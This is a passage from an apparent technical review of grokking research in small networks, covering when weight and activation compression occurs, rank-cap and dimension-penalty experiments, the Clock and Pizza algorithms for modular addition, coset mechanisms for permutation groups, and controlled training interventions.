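The simpler network that Mehendale and Chopra trained, with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, reached 100% test accuracy without coming to depend on fewer directions. The output count for its input weights was 122 of 128 directions both before the onset and at step 20,000, and 127 at the end of training. Networks trained on random labels needed 123. The accuracy count did fall, from 110 at step 12,500, around the onset, to 65 at step 20,000. This looked like compression, but it reflected growth in the median margin, from 0.11 to 0.47 over the same steps.

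The loss function explains part of the difference from the transformer. Squared-error loss trains the network to output 1 for the right answer and 0 for all the others. This target has equal power at every frequency, so leaving out one frequency changes the output by √(2/97), or about 14%, which is more than the 10% that the output count allows. But when Mehendale and Chopra trained the same network with the usual classification loss, it still needed about 120 directions just before and just after the onset. The number fell to between 70 and 81 only later.

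They attribute the rest of the difference to the architecture. The transformer uses one embedding for both numbers, and about four frequencies hold 90% of that embedding's Fourier power. The MLP block therefore receives an input that already lies in a few directions. The simpler network has separate weights for each number, so each frequency takes up four directions instead of two. It also spreads its weights over most of the 48 frequencies.

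The effective rank of the simpler network did eventually fall by about 10%, starting about 6,400 steps after the onset. This fall was caused by AdamW, the standard training algorithm in this work. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, plus a tiny constant, ε, that prevents division by zero. Late in training, the gradients became so small that this estimate was smaller than ε. AdamW then behaved like plain gradient descent with a very large learning rate, and the strongest directions grew while the others stayed the same size. When Mehendale and Chopra raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ at step 20,000, the effective rank rose slightly and test accuracy stayed at 100%. A late fall in effective rank therefore need not reflect how a network generalises.

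### Imposing low rank from the start

To test whether low rank helps a network generalise, Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank of a transformer's matrices throughout training. They wrote a matrix W as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W could not exceed r. Writing a matrix as a product changes how it trains even without an effective cap, so they compared each cap with a factorised control, which has the same product form but an r too large to limit the rank.

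| Cap (r) | W_in: runs that grokked | W_in: average onset | W_E: runs that grokked | W_E: average onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | none |

The finished solution uses only about 13 directions of W_in and eight of W_E, so most of these rank caps were well above what it needs. Even so, capping W_in at 32 made almost no difference, and lower caps made grokking less reliable. Capping W_E stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking within 25,000 steps. The averages leave out failed runs, so the lower averages for W_E are not good evidence of a speed-up. The results are also noisy, with only five runs per setting, and a W_E cap of 24 did much better than a cap of 32 for no obvious reason. Still,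 nothing in the table suggests that low rank makes grokking happen much earlier.

In the simpler network, factorising the input weights at full rank moved the onset of grokking from step 12,483 to step 1,667. With the rank capped at 32, the onset came at step 4,133, about a third of the steps the ordinary network took but two and a half times as many as the full-rank factorised control took. The rank limit therefore slowed grokking, although without the control it would have appeared to speed it up.

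Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause. Their rank caps are strong evidence that low rank alone does not make a network generalise sooner. They are weaker evidence about compression later in training, because a cap applied from the first step also restricts the network while it is still learning useful frequencies.

### An early fall in spectral entropy

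Two other studies, which measured activations instead of weights, report that compression comes before generalisation. The two measurements can differ because a direction in the weights that no input excites adds to the weights' rank but not to the variation in the activations.

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the pairs. They took the activation vectors just before the output layer for 512 training pairs and computed the share of the variance in each of 128 directions. Spectral entropy is the entropy of these shares divided by its maximum, so it ranges from 0 to 1. It fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%. This corresponds to a fall in effective rank from about 44 directions to 19.

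In all ten runs, spectral entropy fell rapidly, by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, before test accuracy reached 99%. The fall came 1,020 steps earlier on average. This is compatible with Mehendale and Chopra's results, where the second fall also began before the onset. But test accuracy in their runs took 1,060 steps to rise from about 50% to 95%, so a fall 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy doesn't show that compression came before the rise in accuracy.

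Truong and colleagues also describe 0.609 as a critical threshold that spectral entropy crosses before generalisation in every run. But 0.609 is the average value at the step when the networks reached 99%, and individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since they report that spectral entropy falls steadily, a network that generalised at 0.654 had not yet crossed 0.609. An average taken at the point of generalisation can't be evidence that compression comes first.

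They then tried to prevent the compression. At every training step, they replaced 10% of each example's activation vector with the vector of another example. This delayed generalisation from step 14,360 to step 19,420 on average. When they also rescaled the weights to match their size in ordinary runs, the average was step 22,664, and 28 of 30 networks generalised. They take this as evidence that the fall in entropy drives generalisation, though they accept that side effects of the mixing could also explain the delay.

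Such side effects are a serious alternative explanation. Mixing unrelated examples multiplies the variance in every direction by about the same factor (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so each direction's share of the variance, and therefore the spectral entropy, stays nearly unchanged. Mixing therefore doesn't block compression directly, but it adds noise to every training example, which could slow learning regardless of the entropy. Truong and colleagues also report that mixing kept spectral entropy above the threshold, yet all ten networks trained with mixing alone still generalised.

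One of their comparisons shows that compression is not enough for generalisation. A network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, memorised its training data, and its spectral entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, a much larger drop than in any transformer. But its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The few directions it kept had almost no correlation with the Fourier waves, whereas in the transformers the match with those waves improved as entropy fell.

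### Speeding up grokking with a penalty on dimension

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, reports that compression came much further ahead of generalisation and that intervening had a much larger effect. The main network had several layers and no attention, and was trained with a fairly weak weight decay of 0.1. It used LayerNorm, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size. In the four ordinary runs that grokked, the participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer fell to half its initial value at about step 19,100, and generalisation came at about step 283,400.

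Kazanskii then added a penalty called geometric dimensionality regularisation (GeomDR). For each hidden layer, it measures the variance in each direction of the activations and adds to the loss all the variance outside the d strongest directions, where d is a target the researcher chooses. The penalty started only after an initial period of ordinary training. In the best results for each network and task, shown below, it started at step 2,000 in the networks without attention and at step 1,000 or 8,000 in the transformers:

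| Network and task | Ordinary training | With GeomDR |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention, addition | 362,100 | 6,900 |
| Without attention, division | 330,900 | 8,400 |
| Without attention, permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 |
| Transformer, addition | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Transformer, division | 89,400 | 48,700 |
| Transformer, permutations | 72,600 | 48,900 |

The averages count a failed run as generalising at the end of the training budget (500,000 steps for the networks without attention). That inflates some of the ordinary figures, but a speed-up this large is clearly real. It is less clear that lower dimension caused it.

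The ordinary networks took another 264,300 steps to generalise after their dimension halved at step 19,100. With the penalty, generalisation followed the halving within 2,000 to 3,000 steps. Halving the dimension is therefore not enough to bring on generalisation soon afterwards, and the penalty must do something that the natural halving does not.

The choice of target also mattered less than expected. Targets of 16 and 64 directions both averaged about 7,000 steps on addition, although the larger target left the activations with a higher dimension. Targets of eight or fewer gave slower and more variable results. In transformers, a target of four directions helped at a width of 32 but hurt wider networks. At a width of 128, all five ordinary transformers grokked within 200,000 steps, but only one of the five with the penalty did.

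The penalty also discourages large activations, so it may act partly like stronger weight decay. Raising weight decay alone, from 0.1 to 1.0, cut the average on addition to 27,200 steps. A useful control would penalise the same amount of variance without favouring low dimension, but Kazanskii doesn't report one, so the experiment has no counterpart to the factorised control.

The closest comparison from Mehendale and Chopra gave the opposite result. From the first step, they penalised the sum of the singular values of the input weights in their simpler network. This lowered the effective rank from 116 to 79 before the onset and delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. But that network's solution uses nearly all its directions, so compression was likely to hurt it.

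### Compression long after generalisation

Other researchers place compression at or after the transition. David Yunis and colleagues reported in 2024 that validation loss drops during grokking when the network finds low-rank solutions in all its weight matrices at once. Truong, also the first author of the spectral-entropy study, disputes this based on much longer runs.

In the main experiments, Truong trained networks without attention for 200,000 steps on addition and multiplication modulo 59. Truong kept the overall size of the weights constant within each run and tracked the effective rank of the embedding, calculated from squared singular values. In the networks that grokked fastest on addition, the effective rank was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90% and about 7 at the end of training. Compression followed generalisation by a median of 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for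 multiplication.

This lag exists because of how compression is defined. Truong dates it to the first step after the onset at which the embedding has completed 90% of the fall in effective rank that remained at the onset, so any further fall, however small, produces a lag. Suppose the effective rank starts at 90, is 20 at the onset and settles at 10. Seven-eighths of the compression happens before the network generalises, but the embedding counts as compressed only when its rank reaches 11.

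The length of the lag is still informative because it shows how long the embedding keeps changing. The lag was at least 10,000 steps at every tolerance Truong tried, so the effective rank at the onset can be misleading. In two sets of addition networks with slightly different weight sizes, the effective rank was 46 and 48 at the onset. The second set later compressed to about 12. The first fell only to 42, which shows that an embedding can stay high-dimensional in a network with a test accuracy of about 99%.

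Truong's most useful measure is the share of the total fall completed by the onset, which would be 0.875 in the example above. In a separate set of runs, this share was 0.66 in a network without attention and 0.87 in a transformer without LayerNorm. Adding only LayerNorm to the same transformer lowered it to 0.25. Whether most compression comes before or after generalisation can therefore depend on a design choice with no obvious connection to either. These runs used few seeds, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

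Truong suspected that LayerNorm delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its embeddings, and specified before the test what result would count against this explanation. A transformer that rescaled its embeddings to a standard size, without the rest of LayerNorm, had completed 90% of its compression by the onset of generalisation. This ruled out the explanation, and the reason for the delay remains unknown.

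### Why the dates disagree

| Source | What it measures | When compression counts as having happened | Test accuracy at onset | Timing of compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazanskii | activations in the deepest hidden layer | half the initial value | above 99.9%, held for 100 steps | 264,300 steps before |
| Truong and colleagues | activations before the output layer | a rapid fall | 99% | 1,020 steps before |
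| Mehendale and Chopra | W_in | the steepest point of the second fall | 95% | 905 steps after |
| Truong | the embedding | 90% of the remaining fall | 90% | 17,000 to 18,000 steps after |

Much of the conflict comes from the third column. The transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained could support either order, depending on how compression is dated. Their averages imply that the effective rank of W_in was about 60% of its starting value once the initial weights had decayed, about 47% at the onset and about 24% at the end. A researcher who dated compression by a fall to 70% would place it before step 4,000, both in networks that grok and in networks that don't. One who used a fall to 50% would place it slightly before the onset. Using the steepest fall would place it 905 steps after the onset, and the rule in Truong's audit, which requires a fall to about 26%, would place it later still.

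The decay of the initial weights may also explain some of the long lead in Kazanskii's ordinary runs. With that learning rate and weight decay, the initial weights would have shrunk to about 15% of their original size by step 19,100, when the dimension halved. Kazanskii also says the dimension stayed high for most of training, then collapsed sharply near the transition. This is hard to reconcile with an early halving unless the dimension fell twice, as in W_in. Networks that never generalise could settle whether the decay explains the lead, but Kazanskii left the one ordinary run that failed to grok out of the timing analysis.

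The thresholds for test accuracy bias the comparison in the same direction. A stricter threshold gives a later onset of generalisation, which makes compression look earlier, and the studies with stricter thresholds do report earlier compression. The size of this effect is uncertain. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% changed the lag in Truong's networks by only about 2,000 steps. But in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, some networks stay just below perfect accuracy for a long time. Kazanskii dates generalisation only by the strict criterion, so compression's lead over a 95% onset could be much shorter than 264,300 steps.

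The result also depends on which part of the network is measured. In the transformers that Mehendale and Chopra studied, the embedding's output count reached its half-way point roughly 770 to 980 steps later than the counts for the other matrices. A study of embeddings, such as Truong's, should therefore find later compression than a study of W_in. Truong also cites work by Hilal AlQuabeh and colleagues in which the embedding's rank stayed nearly constant while the next layer compressed. In Kazanskii's networks, the shallow layers changed little and the deepest layer changed most.

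The difference between weights and activations seems less important. In Truong's transformers, both weights and activations had a higher effective rank at the onset than at the end of training. In the spectral-entropy study, entropy also kept falling slowly after generalisation, by 0.039 on average.

LayerNorm doesn't explain why Kazanskii finds compression so early, since both of Kazanskii's architectures use it and it delayed compression in Truong's transformers. The differences in dating can account for most of the disagreement about order, but they don't explain why Kazanskii's penalty works so well when rank caps don't. The two interventions differ in where they act, when they start and whether they set a hard limit. The start time alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the penalty still reduced the average on addition to 21,900 steps when Kazanskii started it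 at step 500.

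## Cases where accuracy and internal structure come apart

As described earlier, linear models grok without learning any features, and Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network generalises without narrowing. Both are exceptions to what we would expect if the rise in accuracy, the geometric structure and the causal control were one change. Networks with the same test accuracy would then have similar internal structure, and they would gain and lose structure and accuracy together. The separation between accuracy and structure is clearer in other trained networks.

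### Two algorithms for modular addition

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one in which every head put the same fixed weight on every position. Both learned the task and represented the numbers as points on circles, but they used different algorithms.

The network with ordinary attention used the Fourier solution that Nanda and colleagues found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It multiplies the waves for a and b, so the score for answer c depends only on a + b − c. The network with fixed attention can't multiply in this way. It used a method they call the Pizza, which starts by averaging the points for a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the direction of that line gives the answer. A midpoint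 can lie on either side of the centre, but the network can remove this ambiguity with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. For example, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which is the same on both sides. The score for answer c is then approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is small when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (1, 2) and (0, 3) both add up to 3. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both pairs, while the Pizza gives it 0.90 for the first and only 0.22 for the second. Adding another frequency helps because numbers far apart on one circle can be close together on another. With k = 2, the Pizza's scores for the same pairs are 0.62 and 0.90, respectively.

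Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two input embeddings. It is 1 if the responses are always identical, as they are when the network uses only the average of the embeddings. Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct-answer logits among input pairs with the same difference, a − b, divided by the standard deviation of those logits across all pairs. A low value means the logit depends mostly on the difference, as in the Pizza.

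| Measure | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Some of the symmetry comes from the architecture, because fixed attention weights both inputs equally. Distance irrelevance is therefore more informative than symmetry here.

Several measures from earlier sections would not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Swapping the whole representation of a number between inputs works in any network that adds correctly. The restricted loss keeps only the part of the logits that depends on a + b. This turns the Pizza's extra factor into a constant of about 0.64 and leaves the same formula as the Clock's. Even a fairly good fit to the logits can be misleading. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network's embedding, the Clock formula still explained about 75% of the variance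 in the logits, although the Pizza formula explained 99%.

In networks trained with attention strengths between the two extremes, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as attention became stronger. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. All the networks in this comparison had circular embeddings and 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, so neither property determined which algorithm a network learned.

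A network can reach perfect accuracy without circular embeddings. In one study, only 34% of the one-layer transformers met a strict test for them, and the rest included networks with 100% accuracy. Some of the accurate ones arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

A network's embedding can also contain circles that the network barely uses. The Pizza network's embedding had six. Three of them were enough for most of its correct answers (the paper gives both 91.4% and 99.7%), while the other three gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the weaker three formed early in training to handle pairs on opposite sides of the main circles, and remained after the network mostly stopped using them.

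### A dispute about permutation groups

Researchers can agree on which algorithm networks use for modular addition, but they have not agreed on which one networks use to combine permutations (reorderings of a set of objects).

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that these networks multiply matrices from a representation, which assigns each permutation a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones. The rotations in the Fourier solution play the same role for modular addition. To score answer c, the network would multiply the matrices for a, b and the inverse of c, then add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, called the trace, is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

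Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, using ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They also found that the weights concentrated on particular irreducible representations, but concluded that the networks work by checking where individual objects end up.

Suppose a neuron checks whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves that object to some intermediate place, and the second moves the contents of exactly one place to place 5. The object ends up in place 5 only if these two places are the same. The neuron gives each place a number, such as −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and takes the difference between the numbers for the two places. The difference is zero only if the places match. But ReLU also turns negative differences into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed must detect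 those mismatches.

The permutations that pass such a check form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks that a subgroup divides the whole group into. A subgroup is a set of permutations, such as those that leave object 1 in place, where combining any two gives another in the set. Five objects give 25 such checks, which together identify every permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. More than 99% of the neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most had inputs that were practically constant within each coset. They then altered the finished five-object networks:

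| Change to the network | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of both numbers each neuron receives | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of only one | 0% | 22 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 4.8 |

The absolute-value result is the best evidence for the coset account. If each neuron only has to show whether two numbers cancel, one absolute-value neuron can replace two ReLU neurons, so switching from ReLU to absolute value should lower the loss. The matrix account doesn't predict this. Exchanging the embeddings is less informative because the order of the two permutations matters in this task, so both accounts predict failure.

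Stander and colleagues also proved that counting shared cosets can make the logits correlate with the traces of a representation. The correlation that Chughtai and colleagues reported is therefore compatible with both algorithms. The concentrated weights show which patterns a network contains, but they don't identify the algorithm either, because more than one procedure can use those patterns.

A 2026 experiment tried to distinguish between the accounts using two groups of 104 elements. The dihedral group contains the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon. The dicyclic group's irreducible representations have the same traces, but its subgroups are different. Measures based only on traces are the same for both groups, so they couldn't explain any difference between the trained networks.

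The experimenter trained one-layer transformers on the dihedral and dicyclic groups and tested whether a simple classifier could identify cosets from the activations. It often could, but a classifier restricted to the irreducible representations the network used did at least as well on average. Full matrices explained more of the variance in the logits than traces alone. The gain was 7.4% of the variance for the dihedral group and 5.5% for the dicyclic group, which is not a significant difference.

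This result doesn't settle the dispute because the classifier tests covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide. Most of the neurons that Stander and colleagues describe use subgroups that aren't normal. For permutations of five objects, the only normal subgroup that gives a useful check is the set of even permutations. The experiment therefore didn't test the main coset mechanism. A classifier also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

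The networks learned the dihedral group more easily than the dicyclic group. Networks trained on the dihedral group grokked in 35 of 38 runs, after about 20,000 epochs on average. Those trained on the dicyclic group grokked in 29 of 38 runs, after about 40,000 epochs on average, and six of the failed runs never got beyond memorisation. Trained networks can therefore look alike on the available measures even after very different plateaus.

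### Memorising and generalising neurons side by side

A network can also generalise perfectly while much of it is still memorising. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 97 with 35% of the training labels randomised. The networks had one hidden layer of 500 neurons with a squaring activation, and they trained on half of the pairs. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can reproduce them only by memorising them.

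Without weight decay, the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training data, including the wrong labels, and unseen pairs. Their neurons fell into two groups, one with a high Fourier IPR (close to a single frequency) and one with a low IPR.

Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time in two different orders. When they started with the least periodic neurons, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong labels but remained accurate on unseen pairs and on training pairs with correct labels. Overall training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of training labels that were correct. When they started with the most periodic neurons, accuracy on unseen pairs fell but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network uses different neurons to generalise and to memorise the wrong labels, because general damage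 to the network would have impaired both abilities.

Generalisation therefore doesn't require every neuron to be periodic, just as Swaroop's networks showed that periodic neurons don't guarantee generalisation.

Weight decay changed the mix of neurons. At a value of 15, almost all the neurons became periodic, and the network gave the true answers even for training pairs with wrong labels, so its training accuracy was lower than its test accuracy. BatchNorm standardises each neuron's output and then multiplies it by a learned weight. It hardly changed the distribution of IPRs, but the network learned smaller weights for the less periodic neurons. Two networks can therefore have similar proportions of periodic neurons but rely on them to different degrees.

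With regularisation such as weight decay, the networks first reached high accuracy on both training and unseen pairs. They later stopped reproducing the wrong labels they had memorised, and training accuracy fell suddenly. A network can therefore generalise before it has finished removing its memorised solution. This may not hold in ordinary grokking, because wrong labels keep the memorising neurons useful even after the network generalises.

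### Accuracy lost after grokking

Test accuracy can also fall long after a network has generalised. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked around step 1 million and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With a small amount of weight decay, test accuracy declined only slightly.

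A follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), reports the same pattern in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The paper describes the fall in test accuracy as a return to chance, which would be less than 1%, but its figures show a smaller drop. Average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, and in the run the paper examines most closely, it fell from 100% to 60%.

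They tracked the collapse with two measures computed from the weights alone. The first, α, describes how quickly the number of large singular values falls off in a weight matrix. A lower α means that a few directions dominate more strongly, and their theory puts the ideal value at about 2. For the second, they randomly shuffled the entries of a matrix and counted the singular values that were still far larger than a random matrix should have. They called these outliers correlation traps. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their values, so a trap can be a sign that a few weights have become extremely large.

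| Modular addition | Before grokking | At peak accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, one run | 13% | 100% | 60% |
| Share of the embedding's Fourier power in three frequencies | 28% | 89% | 12% |
| Average α | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Correlation traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

The traps are the clearest sign, because they appeared only in the collapsed networks. But they don't show how much accuracy a network has lost, since the digit network with weight decay also developed them and its accuracy barely fell.

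α is less reliable. In modular addition it returned almost to its level before grokking, so on its own it can't distinguish a collapsed network from one that hasn't yet generalised. In the digit network it moved the other way, from 2.9 to 1.1. The 2025 paper describes the fall below 2 as coming before the drop in accuracy, whereas the 2026 paper places it just after. Other measures missed the collapse of the digit network. For example, the share of inactive neurons generally kept rising, both while test accuracy improved and while it fell.

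The same three Fourier frequencies were the strongest in the embedding at all three stages, but their share of its power did not always rise with accuracy. The network got 13% of unseen pairs right when they held 28% of the power, and 60% right when they held only 12%. Prakash and Martin say that the attention keys, which help set how much weight a head puts on each number, remained tightly tied to these frequencies. But their figures show that the share of the keys' power in the three frequencies also fell, from about 89% to 14%.

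The network may have kept its Fourier solution for modular addition after accuracy collapsed, although the collapse has been called catastrophic forgetting. When the logits were averaged over all pairs, the power at the strongest frequency was 48 times as high after the collapse as at peak accuracy. The average includes training pairs, so memorisation could have raised the power. However, a pure lookup table would add equal power at every frequency, and the three main frequencies still had very unequal power.

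Another explanation is that noise from the large weights grew faster than the Fourier solution's margin. That would reverse the process that first raised accuracy. Computing the restricted loss in the collapsed network would help test this.

### Different weights, the same function

Networks that solve a task equally well can also keep their solutions in unrelated directions. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, Schiffman looked for what such networks have in common. The method takes three steps:

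1. Record one layer's activations on many inputs, to find the directions that vary.
2. Calculate how much small changes in those activations would alter the outputs, to find the directions that matter.
3. Rank directions by the two properties combined, and keep the highest-ranked ones as the core.

Schiffman then checked each core with ablation and keep-only tests.

The simplest test used three one-layer transformers that predicted the next symbol in a random sequence. Each of the four symbols either repeated, with probability 0.75, or was followed by the next in a fixed cycle, so the best possible accuracy was 75%. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common, but each network had a core of three directions out of 64. Accuracy stayed at 74.8% when only the core was kept and fell to between 24% and 26%, about chance, when the core was removed. Removing three random directions instead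 had no effect.

The three cores were almost perpendicular to one another, as expected by chance, since random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by only about 5%. But the cores matched in how their contents changed from one symbol to the next. Schiffman fitted a matrix to those changes in each network and compared its eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches and rotates, with those of the process that generated the sequences. The eigenvalues agreed to within about 0.02. Comparing only the cores' directions would have missed that the networks had learned the same process.

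The modular addition networks show that a core can change substantially after a network has generalised. All three transformers reached 100% test accuracy by epoch 800. At that point, the matrix that moved each core from one answer to the next consisted of rotations, as in the Fourier solution, although the frequencies differed between networks. Schiffman then trained them to epoch 20,000. With weight decay on, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 and came to use nearly all of the 26 available frequencies. In copies trained without weight decay from epoch 900, the cores stayed compact.

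The number of directions that were enough for good performance stayed about the same, but Schiffman had to remove a growing number of directions before accuracy fell to chance. The networks were therefore adding redundant copies of the solution.

Weight decay can cause a solution to spread across several frequencies because spreading it out can make the weights smaller overall. If one frequency alone supplies a margin of 1, its squared size is 1. If four equally useful frequencies supply 0.25 each, their squared sizes add up to 0.25.

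Truong found the opposite of this growth in networks without attention, whose embeddings mostly kept compressing for thousands of steps after generalisation. The reason for the difference is unclear. Test accuracy can't help explain the difference because accuracy was already close to its maximum in both cases.

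## Training experiments that impose or remove structure

To test whether a structure helps a network to generalise, researchers must change the structure during training and check whether, and when, the network still generalises. Observing that the structure forms before the network generalises is not enough to show that it helps.

Experiments that impose or remove a structure can support three different claims about it. The structure is necessary if networks that lack it never generalise. It is sufficient if networks that are given it generalise reliably, even in conditions where they otherwise wouldn't. It affects only speed if networks generalise with or without it, but at different times. Failures are hard to classify because a network that hasn't generalised by the end of an experiment might have done so with more training.

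Changes to training also have side effects, so these experiments need controls:

- Matched loss: an added loss changes the gradients whatever structure it encodes, so the comparison should use a loss of the same form and strength.
- Wrong structure: one version of that loss should encode a structure that doesn't fit the task, to show whether the content matters.
- Matched weight norm: the weight norm is the overall size of the weights, and it affects when a network groks even if nothing else changes.
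- Enough seeds: if all three treated networks generalise and none of three controls does, Fisher's exact test still gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10.

Mehendale and Chopra compared their rank caps with factorised networks, which are a control of this kind. Kazanskii's penalty on dimension had no such control. The experiments described earlier that suppressed part of the gradient changed how the weights moved rather than which structure they formed.

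### Grouping inputs with an added loss

Howe used all of these controls in one experiment. The networks were one-layer transformers without LayerNorm, trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 97 for up to 50,000 epochs. Howe added a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of grouped training examples together and pushes the others apart. It takes the 128-number vector just before the output layer, maps it to 64 numbers with a learned matrix and scales the result to length 1. If zᵢ is the result for example i and P(i) is the set of other examples in its group, the added loss for that example is

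−(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{q in P(i)} ln [ exp(zᵢ·z_q / 0.1) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(zᵢ·z_a / 0.1) ]

The loss is low when an example is much more similar to its own group than to everything else. Howe weighted it by 0.1, 0.3 or 1.0 and changed only the grouping between versions. The first version grouped pairs with the same sum. Modulo 7, for example, (3, 5), (2, 6) and (0, 1) form one group because they all add to 1. The second version grouped pairs with the same difference, a − b, so (3, 5) joined (0, 2) and (4, 6). The third assigned examples to groups at random, with the same group sizes as the first.

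| Training | Runs that generalised | Median time, relative to the same seed's ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Same-sum groups | 22 of 30 | 1.17, 1.22 and 0.80 at the three strengths |
| Same-difference groups | 14 of 15 | 1.25 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | at least 2.2 |
| Ordinary loss, weight norm copied from same-sum runs | 0 of 15 | at least 2.2 |

The gap between same-sum and random groups has a p-value of about 10⁻⁷. The test treats all runs as independent. The 30 same-sum runs used only ten seeds, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much. The grouping therefore affects whether a network generalises within the budget.

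The last row is a control for a side effect of the same-sum loss, which raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Howe recorded the norm at every epoch of these runs, then trained new networks with only the ordinary loss and rescaled their weights to the recorded norm after each step. None generalised, so a larger norm can't explain why same-sum networks do. The rescaled networks' logits grew to around 10,000, and they became almost certain of their answers, including wrong ones. Networks with an added loss kept their average confidence at around 0.6 to 0.7, whether their groups were meaningful or random. Because the control matches only the total norm, it doesn't show how an ordinary network would behave with large weights and moderate logits.

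### Why difference groups don't block generalisation

Grouping by difference looks like the wrong lesson for a network learning to add, but it needs the same ingredients. The cosine of the difference is

cos(w(a−b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the cosine of the sum is the same expression with a minus sign. Both tasks need the numbers on circles and the same products of waves. The contrastive loss also acts on a 64-number projection of a 128-number vector, so a network has room to represent the difference in some directions and the sum in others.

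Random groups have no such overlap with addition, and a network can satisfy them only by memorising which examples belong together. At the highest strength, random groups even delayed memorisation of the training answers until epoch 10,000 to 15,000.

This comparison leaves open whether networks need compatible features or only a grouping with some learnable rule. Howe (2026) tested this in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* by grouping pairs by size. Two pairs belonged to the same group if their first numbers were in the same band of ten and their second numbers were too. That rule is easy to learn, and the groups were about as large as the same-sum groups. Only one of 15 runs generalised, compared with none of 20 with random groups, and the difference isn't significant. A grouping therefore needs more than a learnable rule to help networks generalise.

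Howe's explanation that periodic features can't express the bands is too strong. Any function of a number modulo 97 is a sum of waves, so they can, but a band with sharp edges needs many frequencies and the Fourier solution uses only a few. The bands also seem to delay generalisation rather than rule it out, because several of the failed runs had substantial test accuracy when training stopped.

Howe concludes that the grokking delay is the time a network takes to form the right structure. The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Random groups stopped both Fourier structure and generalisation from appearing, as they would if the structure were necessary. But the random-group loss also rewards memorisation throughout training, so weight decay can't remove the part of the network that memorises, and noise from that part could hide a working rule. Doshi and colleagues found that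 networks without attention can generalise even when they also have to memorise random labels, but they randomised only 35% of the labels, whereas the random groups covered every training example.

The same-sum groups don't show sufficiency either. Eight of the 30 runs failed to generalise in time, although all ten ordinary runs succeeded.

### Stalled runs and the effect on speed

The correct grouping made some networks generalise much earlier and others much later. With one seed, the ordinary run generalised at epoch 5,500, and the same-sum runs generalised at epochs 5,100, 2,850 and 2,000 as the strength increased. At the highest strength, six of ten networks generalised earlier than their ordinary counterparts, two generalised later and two had not generalised when training stopped. At the two lower strengths, the median run generalised later than with ordinary training.

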